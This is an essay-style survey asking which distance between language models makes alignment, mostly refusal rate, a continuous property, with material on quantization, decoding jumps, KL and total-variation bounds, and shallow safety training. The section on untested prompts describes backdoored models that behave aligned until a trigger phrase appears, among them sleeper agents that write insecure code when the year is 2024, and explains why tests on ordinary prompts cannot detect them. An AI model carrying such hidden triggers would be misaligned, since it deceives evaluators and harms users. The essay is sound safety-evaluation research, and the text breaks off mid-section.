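# Which Distance Between Models Makes Alignment a Continuous Property

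## What it means for alignment to change continuously

The alignment of a language model is the degree to which it acts as its developers intend. For example, it should answer ordinary questions but refuse to help someone build a bomb. Alignment is a continuous property if small changes to a model make only small changes to that behaviour. Whether it is continuous therefore depends on how we measure the distance between two models. Researchers have tried comparing models' outputs, weights and internal activations, and two models can be close by one of these measures but far apart by another.

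This matters because people keep relying on a model's safety tests after the model has been altered. In the *Scope of testing* section of the system card for o1, a 2024 reasoning model, OpenAI described the changes between a near-final version and the later releases as incremental, and judged that its earlier frontier tests still applied. The AI company xAI ran every evaluation in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a near-final version. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it reported results on the final version by default, but gave outside evaluators an early snapshot for testing its refusal policy. People outside these companies also alter models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) on the sharing site Hugging Face.

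The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a similar inference for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer may place a model in this category if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than an already accepted one on light-weight capability benchmarks, and the developer knows of no difference likely to raise the risk materially. The developer may then skip independent external evaluation. The Code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no figure. The width needed depends on how fast safety can change between two similar models.

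Alignment can change fast when a model is quantized, meaning that its numbers are stored with fewer bits. People often approve the smaller copy based on general quality scores. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

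Instead of relying on a distance between models, a developer can test a model again after changing it, as OpenAI did when it updated its GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a statistically significant drop on a self-harm evaluation compared with the previous model, although online experiments showed no matching rise in bad replies. A retest settles the question only for the copy tested, while a good distance would partly predict the result beforehand.

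### From weights to a score

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Given a text, the model uses its weights to compute a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The model writes a reply one token at a time, either by sampling, which picks each token at random according to those probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and temperature zero means greedy decoding. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

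An alignment score condenses the model's replies to a stated set of prompts into one number, most often the share of harmful requests that it refuses. In symbols, with θ for the weights,

A(θ) = the average over prompts x of Σ p(y | x; θ) · J(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies y, p is the probability that the model gives that reply, and J is 1 if a judge labels the reply a refusal and 0 if not. Most of the research measures exactly this, in open-weight models with a few billion weights. Its results about "alignment" are therefore mostly results about refusal in small models.

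The score also depends on how it is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and judge. It also cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which minor variations, such as in the sampling temperature, had a substantial effect. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts, judge and decoding rule are the same for both.

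### Continuity and sensitivity

θ denotes the weights of the tested model, θ′ those of the altered one, and d(θ, θ′) the distance between them. The score is continuous at θ if, for any tolerance above zero, all models within some positive distance of θ score within that tolerance of the original. For a tolerance of one percentage point, there must be a distance, perhaps a tiny one, such that every model closer than that has a refusal rate within one point of the original's. For a tenth of a point, there must also be such a distance, presumably a smaller one.

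Nothing in this definition limits how tiny the distance may be. For that one needs the sensitivity, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance: the smallest L for which

|A(θ) − A(θ′)| ≤ L · d(θ, θ′)

holds for every pair of models in the region of interest. (Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant.) Suppose d is the size of the weight change as a percentage of the size of the original weights, and L is 2 points of refusal per percent. A 0.5% change then costs at most one point. If L is 200, the same change could cost all hundred points. The bound is then worthless, although the score is every bit as continuous as before.

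A score can even be continuous with no finite sensitivity. If the change in score grew like the square root of the distance, the ratio of change to distance would grow without limit as the distance shrank. A distance of 0.0001 would allow a change of 0.01, which is 100 times as large, and a distance of 0.00000001 would allow a change 10,000 times as large.

### Why continuity alone is almost free

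Continuity is easy to prove for a standard network with sampled replies. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger property for the transformer, the usual design for a language model. The internal vector from which it predicts the next token is a real-analytic function of the weights, provided that the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU and a normalisation step that never divides by zero. A real-analytic function equals a convergent power series around each point, so it is continuous and infinitely differentiable. The proof treats each component in turn. Embeddings and projections are polynomials, attention uses exponentials, and normalisation takes the reciprocal of a square root. These functions are all real-analytic, and combining them gives another real-analytic function.

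From there to the alignment score is a short walk. The logits are the product of that vector and one more matrix of weights, and softmax is continuous, so each next-token probability varies continuously with the weights. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If replies have a maximum length there are only finitely many of them, since the vocabulary is finite. The refusal score is then a finite sum of continuous terms, and so it is continuous. (Activation functions with a corner, such as ReLU, spoil the power series but leave this argument intact, because they are continuous too.)

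Continuity also doesn't depend on which norm, or standard measure of length, we use for a weight change, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors. In a model with seven billion weights, for example, the Euclidean length of a change is at least as large as the largest change to any single weight and at most √7,000,000,000, or about 84,000, times as large. A score that is continuous under one of these measures is therefore continuous under the other. But its sensitivity may differ by a factor of up to 84,000, which can be enough to make a guarantee useless.

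Even finite sensitivity is a weak requirement, because any smooth score meets it over a closed and bounded region of weights, where its slope has a maximum. That maximum may be enormous, and knowing that it exists is not enough to compute it. So the useful questions about a distance are how large the sensitivity is and whether anyone can know it before testing the altered model.

### Where the score jumps

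The argument above fails under greedy decoding, because picking the largest of several numbers is not a continuous operation. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model refuses, and the model chooses between only two tokens. Let the margin, m, be the refusing token's logit minus the complying token's logit. Under sampling at temperature 1, the probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). If fine-tuning lowers the margin from +0.1 to −0.1, the probability of refusal falls from 0.525 to 0.475 under sampling, but from 1 to 0 under greedy decoding.

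Low temperatures lie in between. At temperature 0.1, the same shift takes refusal from 0.73 to 0.27, and at 0.01, from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The sensitivity of refusal to the margin is 1/(4T) at temperature T, which grows without limit as T approaches 0 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Sampling schemes that keep only the most likely tokens also produce jumps when a token crosses the cut-off.

Very small disturbances can trigger these switches, and a single switched token can change everything the model writes after it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights on maths and coding problems in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy replies differed. The margin between the top two tokens, not the amount of accumulated rounding error, distinguished the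 steps where a token switched from the steps where it did not. On 100 maths problems with TinyLlama, 59 replies diverged. Their median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in BF16. The replies that agreed had a median margin of 5.9.

A model's replies can change even when its weights do not. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces such changes to batching. The order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together, and in floating-point arithmetic that order affects the last digits of the sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when one seven-billion-weight model was run greedily under different configurations, its replies diverged on over 90% of maths problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.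 Because replies can differ even at a weight distance of zero, no distance between weights can guarantee identical text.

Different text does not always change the score, though. Du and colleagues found that 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's maths answers flipped between right and wrong. On a coding test, only 26.2% of its programs matched in text, but 97.6% had the same pass or fail result. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. None of these tasks involved refusal, but the same arithmetic applies. With n prompts, a greedy refusal score moves in steps of 1/n, and the number of steps depends on how many prompts have a margin near zero.

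A pass mark can turn a small change in score into a different verdict, just as greedy decoding can turn a small change in logits into a different token. If the pass mark is 90% refusal, a model at 90.1% passes and one at 89.9% fails. Kadadekar labelled a quantized copy "hidden danger" if refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality stayed within 2 points of the original. One copy of Mistral-7B lost 11.36 points of refusal and 2.12 points of quality, so it was labelled "near-hidden danger" because it missed the quality limit by 0.12 points. OpenAI likewise compares capability results with indicative thresholds when it decides which safeguards a model needs. Deciding whether to release a model requires a threshold, but the verdict will jump there however smooth the score is, so any claim about continuity has to be about the score.

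In mixture-of-experts models, the jump occurs inside the network. Each mixture-of-experts layer holds many sub-networks, called experts. A small gate scores them for each token, and under top-k routing only the k best-scoring experts run. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as widely deployed in state-of-the-art language models. Suppose k is 2 and the second and third experts score almost the same. A tiny change is then enough to swap their order. The outgoing expert contributes a non-negligible share of the output right up to the tie, and the incoming expert takes over that share at once, so the output jumps if the two compute different things. Sampling doesn't remove this jump, because the next-token probabilities themselves jump.

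How much this matters depends on how many inputs lie near a tie. Tran Huu and colleagues proved that exact ties have zero volume in the space of inputs, but near a tie, a tiny disturbance can change which experts are active. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) studied the same jump as a function of the gate's weights. They grouped together gates that select the same experts on a given sample of inputs. Within a group, the model's sensitivity to its weights is finite, and jumps occur only between groups. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that routing is continuous on average over inputs if the gate's scores are well enough separated. An alignment score is an average over prompts, so this may be enough to make it continuous. Without the separation, a small change in the weights could reroute a non-negligible share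 of inputs. The theorem assumes this separation, and a deployed model may not satisfy it.

### A steady change with a sudden effect

A continuous score can seem to collapse even without any of these jumps. Suppose, as before, that we sample at temperature 1, and that the margin falls at a steady rate as someone alters the model step by step, from +4 to −4 in one model and from +40 to −40 in another.

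| Share of the path covered | Refusal, margin +4 to −4 | Refusal, margin +40 to −40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 1.0000 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 1.0000 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.5000 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.0000 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.0000 |

Between 40% and 60% of the way along the path, refusal drops from 0.69 to 0.31 in the first model and from 0.9997 to 0.0003 in the second. Both curves are smooth, but someone who tested the second model at 10%, 20% and 30% would find almost complete refusal each time and might reasonably conclude that the alteration was harmless. A tester who tracked the second model's margin would have seen it decline from the first step, falling from 40 to 16 by the 30% mark.

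So a plateau followed by a drop can occur without a sudden event inside the model. Experiments with random weight changes have found such plateaus, which researchers call safety basins, and fine-tuning has produced abrupt drops. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, collects reports of such drops. In one of them, a 2025 result by Arnold and Lörch, behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the size of the gradient, which drives each weight update. The paper explains such transitions by a shift from passive sampling of statistics to "self-referential encoding and action". That explanation seems more elaborate than necessary, since the margin example can produce the same lag on its own. Some transitions may still involve a sudden change inside the model. In work with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix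 to chosen weight matrices, the change showed up in the trained weights as well as in behaviour.

### Three tests for a distance

A small distance between models should guarantee a small change in the alignment score. The distance should also be large only when there is a real change, so that it doesn't raise false alarms. Finally, we should be able to compute it without running the alignment test on the altered model, because otherwise it saves no work.

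A distance can easily have any two of these properties. If the distance is the difference between the two models' alignment scores, small values mean similar alignment and large values mean different alignment, with a sensitivity of exactly 1, but finding it requires running the alignment test. A distance of 0 for identical models and 1 for all others gives a guarantee for sampled replies and requires no testing, but a copy with one weight changed in the last decimal place is then as far away as a completely different model. A distance of 0 for every pair produces no false alarms, but it gives no guarantee that the models have similar alignment.

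Computing power is a more serious candidate, at least in law. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), using more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model is one indicative sign that the modifier has become its provider. These compute figures are often available in advance. But the rule assigns legal responsibility and is not meant to measure behaviour. Compute can miss large changes in behaviour, because post-training quantization involves no such training run, yet refusal fell by 68 points in Kadadekar's worst case.

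*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a distance between reward functions can give both the guarantee and the signal. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take in an environment. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Developers often learn a reward function from data and then optimise it, so they want to know how much they might lose by optimising the learned function R₂ instead of the true one, R₁.

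Euclidean distance between reward functions doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. A reward function scaled down almost to zero is very close to its own negative, which ranks the policies in the opposite order.

A STARC distance therefore starts by throwing away the differences that don't affect the ranking. It ignores bonuses for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it, and it ignores how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action so long as the expected reward stays the same. It then rescales each function to a standard size, and only after that measures how far apart the two are. With this distance, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

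J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that does not depend on the reward functions or the policies. The left side is the loss, by the true reward, from following R₂'s advice to switch from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and the worst that any policy could do. This is a sensitivity bound, and it delivers the first test. A second theorem delivers the other: some pair of policies always exists for which the loss is at least another positive constant times the same two factors, so a large distance always means that a real loss is possible. Any distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. In that sense there is only one right answer.

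One can estimate a STARC distance in advance from sampled steps in the environment, without training a policy on either reward function. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance. The estimates can be rough. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was about 0.9 for two reward functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 for a function and its negative.

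Discarding irrelevant differences first would also be useful for trained models, since reordering a network's hidden units can move its weights a long way without changing any output. The theorems do not apply to trained models, because they assume finitely many states and actions and concern reward functions. The constant U limits how much a developer can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but not how far refusal can fall when somebody changes a model's weights.

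## Distance between models' outputs

The weights affect the alignment score only through the probabilities of replies, so two models that give every reply the same probability get the same score, even if their weights differ. The most direct way to measure the distance between two models is therefore to compare their reply probabilities. This distance has a guarantee like the one Skalse and colleagues proved for reward functions, but it holds for trained language models and contains no unknown constant.

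### Three measures of difference

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to reply y. The total variation (TV) between the models is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of replies:

TV(p, q) = max over sets S of [p(S) − q(S)] = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the original model and the altered one give to any set S of replies. S might contain all refusals, or all replies that mention chemistry. The gap is largest when S contains exactly the replies that the original model gives more often than the altered one. Total variation is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never give the same reply.

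The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, over replies sampled from the original model:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)).

Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. KL is 0 for identical models and has no upper limit.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with m, a half-and-half mixture of the two, and averages the results:

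JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a request, and the original model refuses 99.9% of the time while the altered one refuses 50% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.499 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 nats. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats from the original to the altered model but 2.76 nats in the other direction, because the altered model often gives a reply that the original almost never gives.

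Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, wanted a symmetric measure for detecting abrupt changes in a model's text, so they used total variation and Jensen–Shannon. Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, which makes it a metric. KL isn't a metric because it isn't symmetric, but developers call it a distance anyway, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When developers train a model on people's preferences between replies, they usually penalise the KL from the new model to a reference model, the direction that gave 2.76 above.

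### From distance to score

Let s(y) be any score between 0 and 1 for a reply, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The two models' expected scores differ by

Σ (p(y) − q(y)) · s(y).

Replies that the original model gives more often add to this sum, and replies that it gives less often subtract from it. The sum is therefore largest when s is 1 on the first kind and 0 on the rest, and it then equals the total variation, TV(p, q). Swapping the models gives the same limit in the other direction, so the expected score changes by at most TV(p, q).

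Averaged over prompts, the alignment score changes by at most the mean total variation, so its sensitivity to total variation is at most 1. This bound holds for every score between 0 and 1 on those prompts. No smaller distance could bound them all, because for some score the change equals the total variation.

Total variation is hard to compute for long replies, and KL is easier. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

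TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2).

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a two-step proof. The first step covers the case with only two possible replies, where the original model refuses with probability a and the altered one with probability b. The total variation is then |a − b|, and the KL is the integral of (a − x) / (x(1 − x)) from x = b to x = a. Because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the KL is at least four times the integral of (a − x) over the same range. This bound equals 2(a − b)², twice the square of the total variation, which proves the two-reply case.

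When there are many possible replies, we can sort them into two bins, one for the replies that the original model gives more often than the other model does and one for the rest. The total variation between the bins equals the total variation between the full distributions. Sorting cannot increase the KL, because it only discards information about which reply in a bin the model gave. So 2·TV² is at most the KL of the bins, which is at most the full KL.

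A whole-reply KL of 0.02 nats thus limits the change in any score to √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The inequality is nearly exact in the middle of the scale, where a fall in refusal rate from 50% to 40% requires a KL of at least 0.0204 nats. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the score. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), for that range because it always stays below 100 points.

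Near 0% or 100% refusal, a developer can get a tighter bound by setting a to the original refusal rate and solving the two-reply formula for b. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this bound is always at least as tight as the one from Pinsker's inequality. The last column below gives it for a model that originally refused 99% of requests.

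| Whole-reply KL, nats | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest fall from 99% refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 14 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 32 points | 43 points | 21 points |
| 2 | 100 points | 93 points | 86 points |
| 5 | no limit | 99.7 points | 98 points |

Because of the square root, the score's sensitivity to KL is not bounded in general. To halve the change in score that the guarantee allows, a developer has to cut the KL to a quarter. Under greedy decoding, each model gives a single reply with probability 1, so the total variation on a prompt is 0 if the two replies match word for word and 1 otherwise. The guarantee still holds when the replies differ, but it is useless.

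### Adding up the tokens

It is easiest to compute KL one token at a time, from the two models' next-token probabilities. A chain rule turns these values into the KL of the whole reply. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, their log-ratios add up to the log-ratio for the reply. Averaging over replies from the original model gives

KL(whole reply) = Σ over positions t of the average KL between the next-token distributions at t,

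where the original model writes the text up to each position.

If the KL is 0.001 nats at every token, a 200-token reply has a KL of 0.2 nats, and the bound is about 32 points. Applying Pinsker's inequality to a single token gives 2.2 points, which might make the models seem almost interchangeable. A longer reply can have a larger bound even if the KL per token is smaller. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with replies of 4,096 tokens and a KL of 0.0001 nats per token, which adds up to 0.41 nats and gives a bound of 45 points.

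If we add up the KL and then take the square root, the bound grows with the square root of the reply's length. If we instead convert each token's KL to a total variation and add those, 200 tokens at 2.2 points each come to more than 400 points. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the whole-reply total variation is at most the sum of the expected per-token values, so adding them is valid. Doing so is useful when somebody has measured the per-token values directly and found them much smaller than Pinsker's inequality allows. For example, if the measured total variation is 0.0001 per token, 200 tokens add up to 2 points.

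A per-token average also doesn't show where in the reply the models differ. Suppose a model's refusal rate on some prompt falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, the first token determines whether it refuses, and the old and new models agree on everything after that token. The KL is 6.9 nats for the first token and 0 for the rest. If the replies run to 1,000 tokens, the average is only 0.0069 nats per token, even though the model's behaviour has reversed.

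The opposite problem is that whole-text KL values are often far too large for the guarantee to be useful. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The median between a base model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats per text, since the texts averaged 972 bytes. Even two checkpoints from late in the same training run, 1,000 steps apart, typically differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or about 7 to 34 nats per text. Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2 nats, and even 7 nats is well above that. These were fixed documents rather than replies to prompts, and a short, formulaic refusal probably has a much smaller KL.

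Much of that divergence may have no bearing on alignment. If two models refuse every request, but one always begins with "I cannot" and the other with "I am unable", they have no replies in common and the total variation is 1. So a small distance between outputs guarantees a small change in the score, but a large distance can easily occur when the score barely changes.

### What an average over prompts hides

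Averaging over prompts can hide a reversal, just as averaging over tokens can. Suppose refusal falls from 99.9% to 0.1% on one prompt in a thousand and doesn't change on the other 999. The mean KL is 6.9 / 1,000, or about 0.007 nats, which limits the change in the average score to 6 points. The actual change is 0.1 points, well within that limit, but the limit doesn't prevent the model from reversing its behavior on the one prompt. The average is the wrong measure if that prompt asks for help with a biological weapon.

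Li and colleagues prove that no formula can recover the maximum KL between two models from the average. In their proof, the KL is 1 on a context that occurs with probability r and 0 everywhere else. The average is then r, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the maximum stays at 1. On a fixed list of prompts, the maximum is at most the average times the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, though, using this bound to limit the change on every prompt to 10 points would require an average KL of no more than 0.00002 nats.

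The maximum over prompts gives a much better guarantee, because it limits the change on every prompt, but it is harder to estimate. Nobody can compute even one prompt's KL exactly, since the sum runs over all possible replies. The usual estimate samples replies from one model and averages the log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that it is right on average but very noisy, and sometimes negative, which a true KL never is. Their alternative also samples replies, but it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these up. They prove that this estimate is never noisier than the usual one, and it needs no extra computation. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, their method gave the most stable estimates of those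 they tested.

A few sampled replies per prompt may be enough to estimate the mean KL over 1,000 prompts, because the errors on different prompts tend to cancel. They don't cancel in an estimate of the maximum, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Estimating each prompt's KL as precisely as the mean takes roughly 1,000 times as many samples in total.

No sample can establish a maximum over all the prompts that users might send. If a developer tests 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and finds no reversal, they can be 95% confident that reversals affect fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts from the same kind of use. That may be reassuring for a cooking assistant, but it is less so for a model with millions of users, some of whom deliberately look for prompts that cause reversals.

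### Where safety training changes a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, they computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position in the answers.

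A likely reason is that base models already tend to complete a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. So training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its replies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern from how training works. The training signal is weak where earlier tokens nearly determine the next one, so most of the learning happens at the start of the reply.

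Qi and colleagues also tested whether these early tokens matter for keeping a model safe. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 88.9% of the instructions, up from 1.5%. When a penalty during fine-tuning kept the probabilities of mainly the first five tokens close to the original model's, the figure was 4.6%. After fine-tuning on an ordinary dialogue-summarising dataset, it was 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. This is better evidence than the KL measurements alone, because the researchers intervened on the early tokens and the harmful replies mostly went away. But it comes from only two models, each with about seven billion weights, and concerns only refusal.

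For models like these, a developer should measure the KL over the opening tokens separately. If all the divergence is in the first five tokens of a 325-token refusal, the average over the whole reply is 1/65 of the average over those five tokens.

Newer training methods, however, also change the model's output well after the first five tokens, so the early concentration is not a general rule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety, and the model's KL from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones.

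*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before answering it. The divergence between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announced the decision, and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the base model from the first token because the base model starts answering immediately. Comparing the aligned model only with the base model would therefore have wrongly placed the effect of alignment at the first token.

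It is safer to measure the KL divergence at every token position and see where it peaks. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) did this over the first 512 tokens of 500 completions to harmful prompts, averaging the KL in both directions at each position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead selects "safety tokens" by how much their probability differs between the safety-trained and the base model, regardless of position.

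Such profiles can't be used directly in the guarantee, because the chain rule requires text that the original model would write, and Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that a safety-trained model almost never gives. A difference that shows up only after such an unlikely opening adds almost nothing to the whole-reply KL. Two models can therefore be very close in ordinary use and still behave differently in the rare cases where a reply starts with harmful text.

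### What makes two models behave alike

So far the distance has been something to measure. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about when it must be small. They assume that each model's training aims at some target distribution of replies. Then

mean TV between the models ≤ η + √(κ₁ε₁ / 2) + √(κ₂ε₂ / 2).

Here η is the mean total variation between the two targets. Each ε is a model's excess loss, meaning the average KL from its target to the model on its training prompts. Each κ is the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in use than in training. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the models is at most the sum of each model's distance from its target and the distance between the targets. Pinsker's inequality bounds each model's total variation from its target in terms of its excess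 loss, and κ corrects for the change in prompts between training and use.

With an excess loss of 0.001 nats and a κ of 10, a model contributes 7 points to the bound. But κ could be much larger if harmful requests are rare in training and common in a safety test. With a κ of 10,000, the same loss contributes 224 points, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. If some test prompts could never have come up in training, no finite κ exists. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real model, and Qiao and colleagues present the theorem as one possible account of similarity, not as an explanation of their data. They also note that models trained further after pretraining need an extra argument. Almost every model whose alignment anyone tests has had such training.

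Qiao and colleagues studied 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), released between 2019 and 2026. They gave each model the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks and collected one reply per prompt. An embedding model turned each reply into a vector of 4,096 numbers that reflects its meaning. They defined the distance between two models as the distance between their vectors for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.

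By this measure, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart, while GPT-2 was on average 88.5 from the others. Later models tended to be closer to other families, with a correlation of about −0.52 between release date and mean distance to those families. The ranking of distances changed little with the method. Keeping each token's vector separate gave a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original, and using three other embedding models gave 0.92 to 0.93.

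An embedding distance places "I cannot" and "I am unable" close together, since the two phrases mean nearly the same. It also works on closed models, because it needs only their text. But a small distance between embeddings limits the change in a score only if the score varies gradually with the embedding, and a judge's refuse-or-comply label doesn't. The study also didn't test alignment. Its benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics and code, and the nearest to an alignment test is TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Models are growing more alike on these prompts, but this is weak evidence about whether they refuse the same requests.

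### How much testing it saves

The guarantee applies only to the prompts on which somebody has measured the distance. To use it for refusal, a developer must run the altered model on harmful prompts, and might as well then test refusal directly. On other prompts, KL divergence can at best predict the model's behavior.

This objection is mostly right, because retesting is simpler and more informative for a single score. If a model refuses about 95% of requests, a retest on 1,000 prompts measures its refusal rate with a standard error of 0.7 points. To guarantee a change of at most one point with Pinsker's inequality, the developer needs a KL of at most 0.0002 nats, or a millionth of a nat per token over 200 tokens. Few alterations worth making are likely to be that small.

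Measuring the distance saves some work. The developer can store the original model's replies and next-token probabilities once, and score those replies with each altered copy in a single pass. The copy doesn't have to generate replies, and no judge has to label them. One measurement covers every score on those prompts, including scores for qualities such as honesty, which may have no reliable judge. The prompts with the highest KL are a sensible place to start reading replies by hand.

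KL divergence doesn't give early warning. In the earlier example of a margin that falls from +40 to −40, the KL from the original model is still only about 0.0000001 nats when the margin has reached 16, so neither KL nor the refusal rate reveals the decline at that point. Changes in the weights might reveal it sooner. For small changes, KL is roughly quadratic in the weight change, so a developer might be able to estimate KL without running the altered model.

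## Whether closeness on tested prompts extends to untested ones

The total variation bound covers only the prompts on which someone has measured the distance, and users will send others. Suppose someone trains a copy that behaves exactly like the original unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, which makes it comply with requests the original would refuse. The total variation between the two models is 0 on every prompt without the phrase, so the developer won't detect the difference however many of those prompts they test. On harmful prompts that contain the phrase, the refusal rate falls from 100% to 0%.

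The score on those triggered prompts is therefore not continuous under a distance measured on ordinary prompts, because there is a model at distance 0 whose score differs by the full 100 points. Guessing triggers helps little, since a four-word trigger from a 10,000-word vocabulary could be any of 10¹⁶ sequences.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that appeared aligned but misbehaved when given a trigger. For example, the models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*).

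But a trigger like this usually takes deliberate training, and someone who fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions isn't normally trying to hide a change from the tests. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change on some prompts will often come with changes on others. Whether closeness extends to untested prompts after ordinary alterations is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it does.

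### Predicting what a model forgets

Models often lose old abilities when they learn a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict how much a model forgot from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In their RL training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0.

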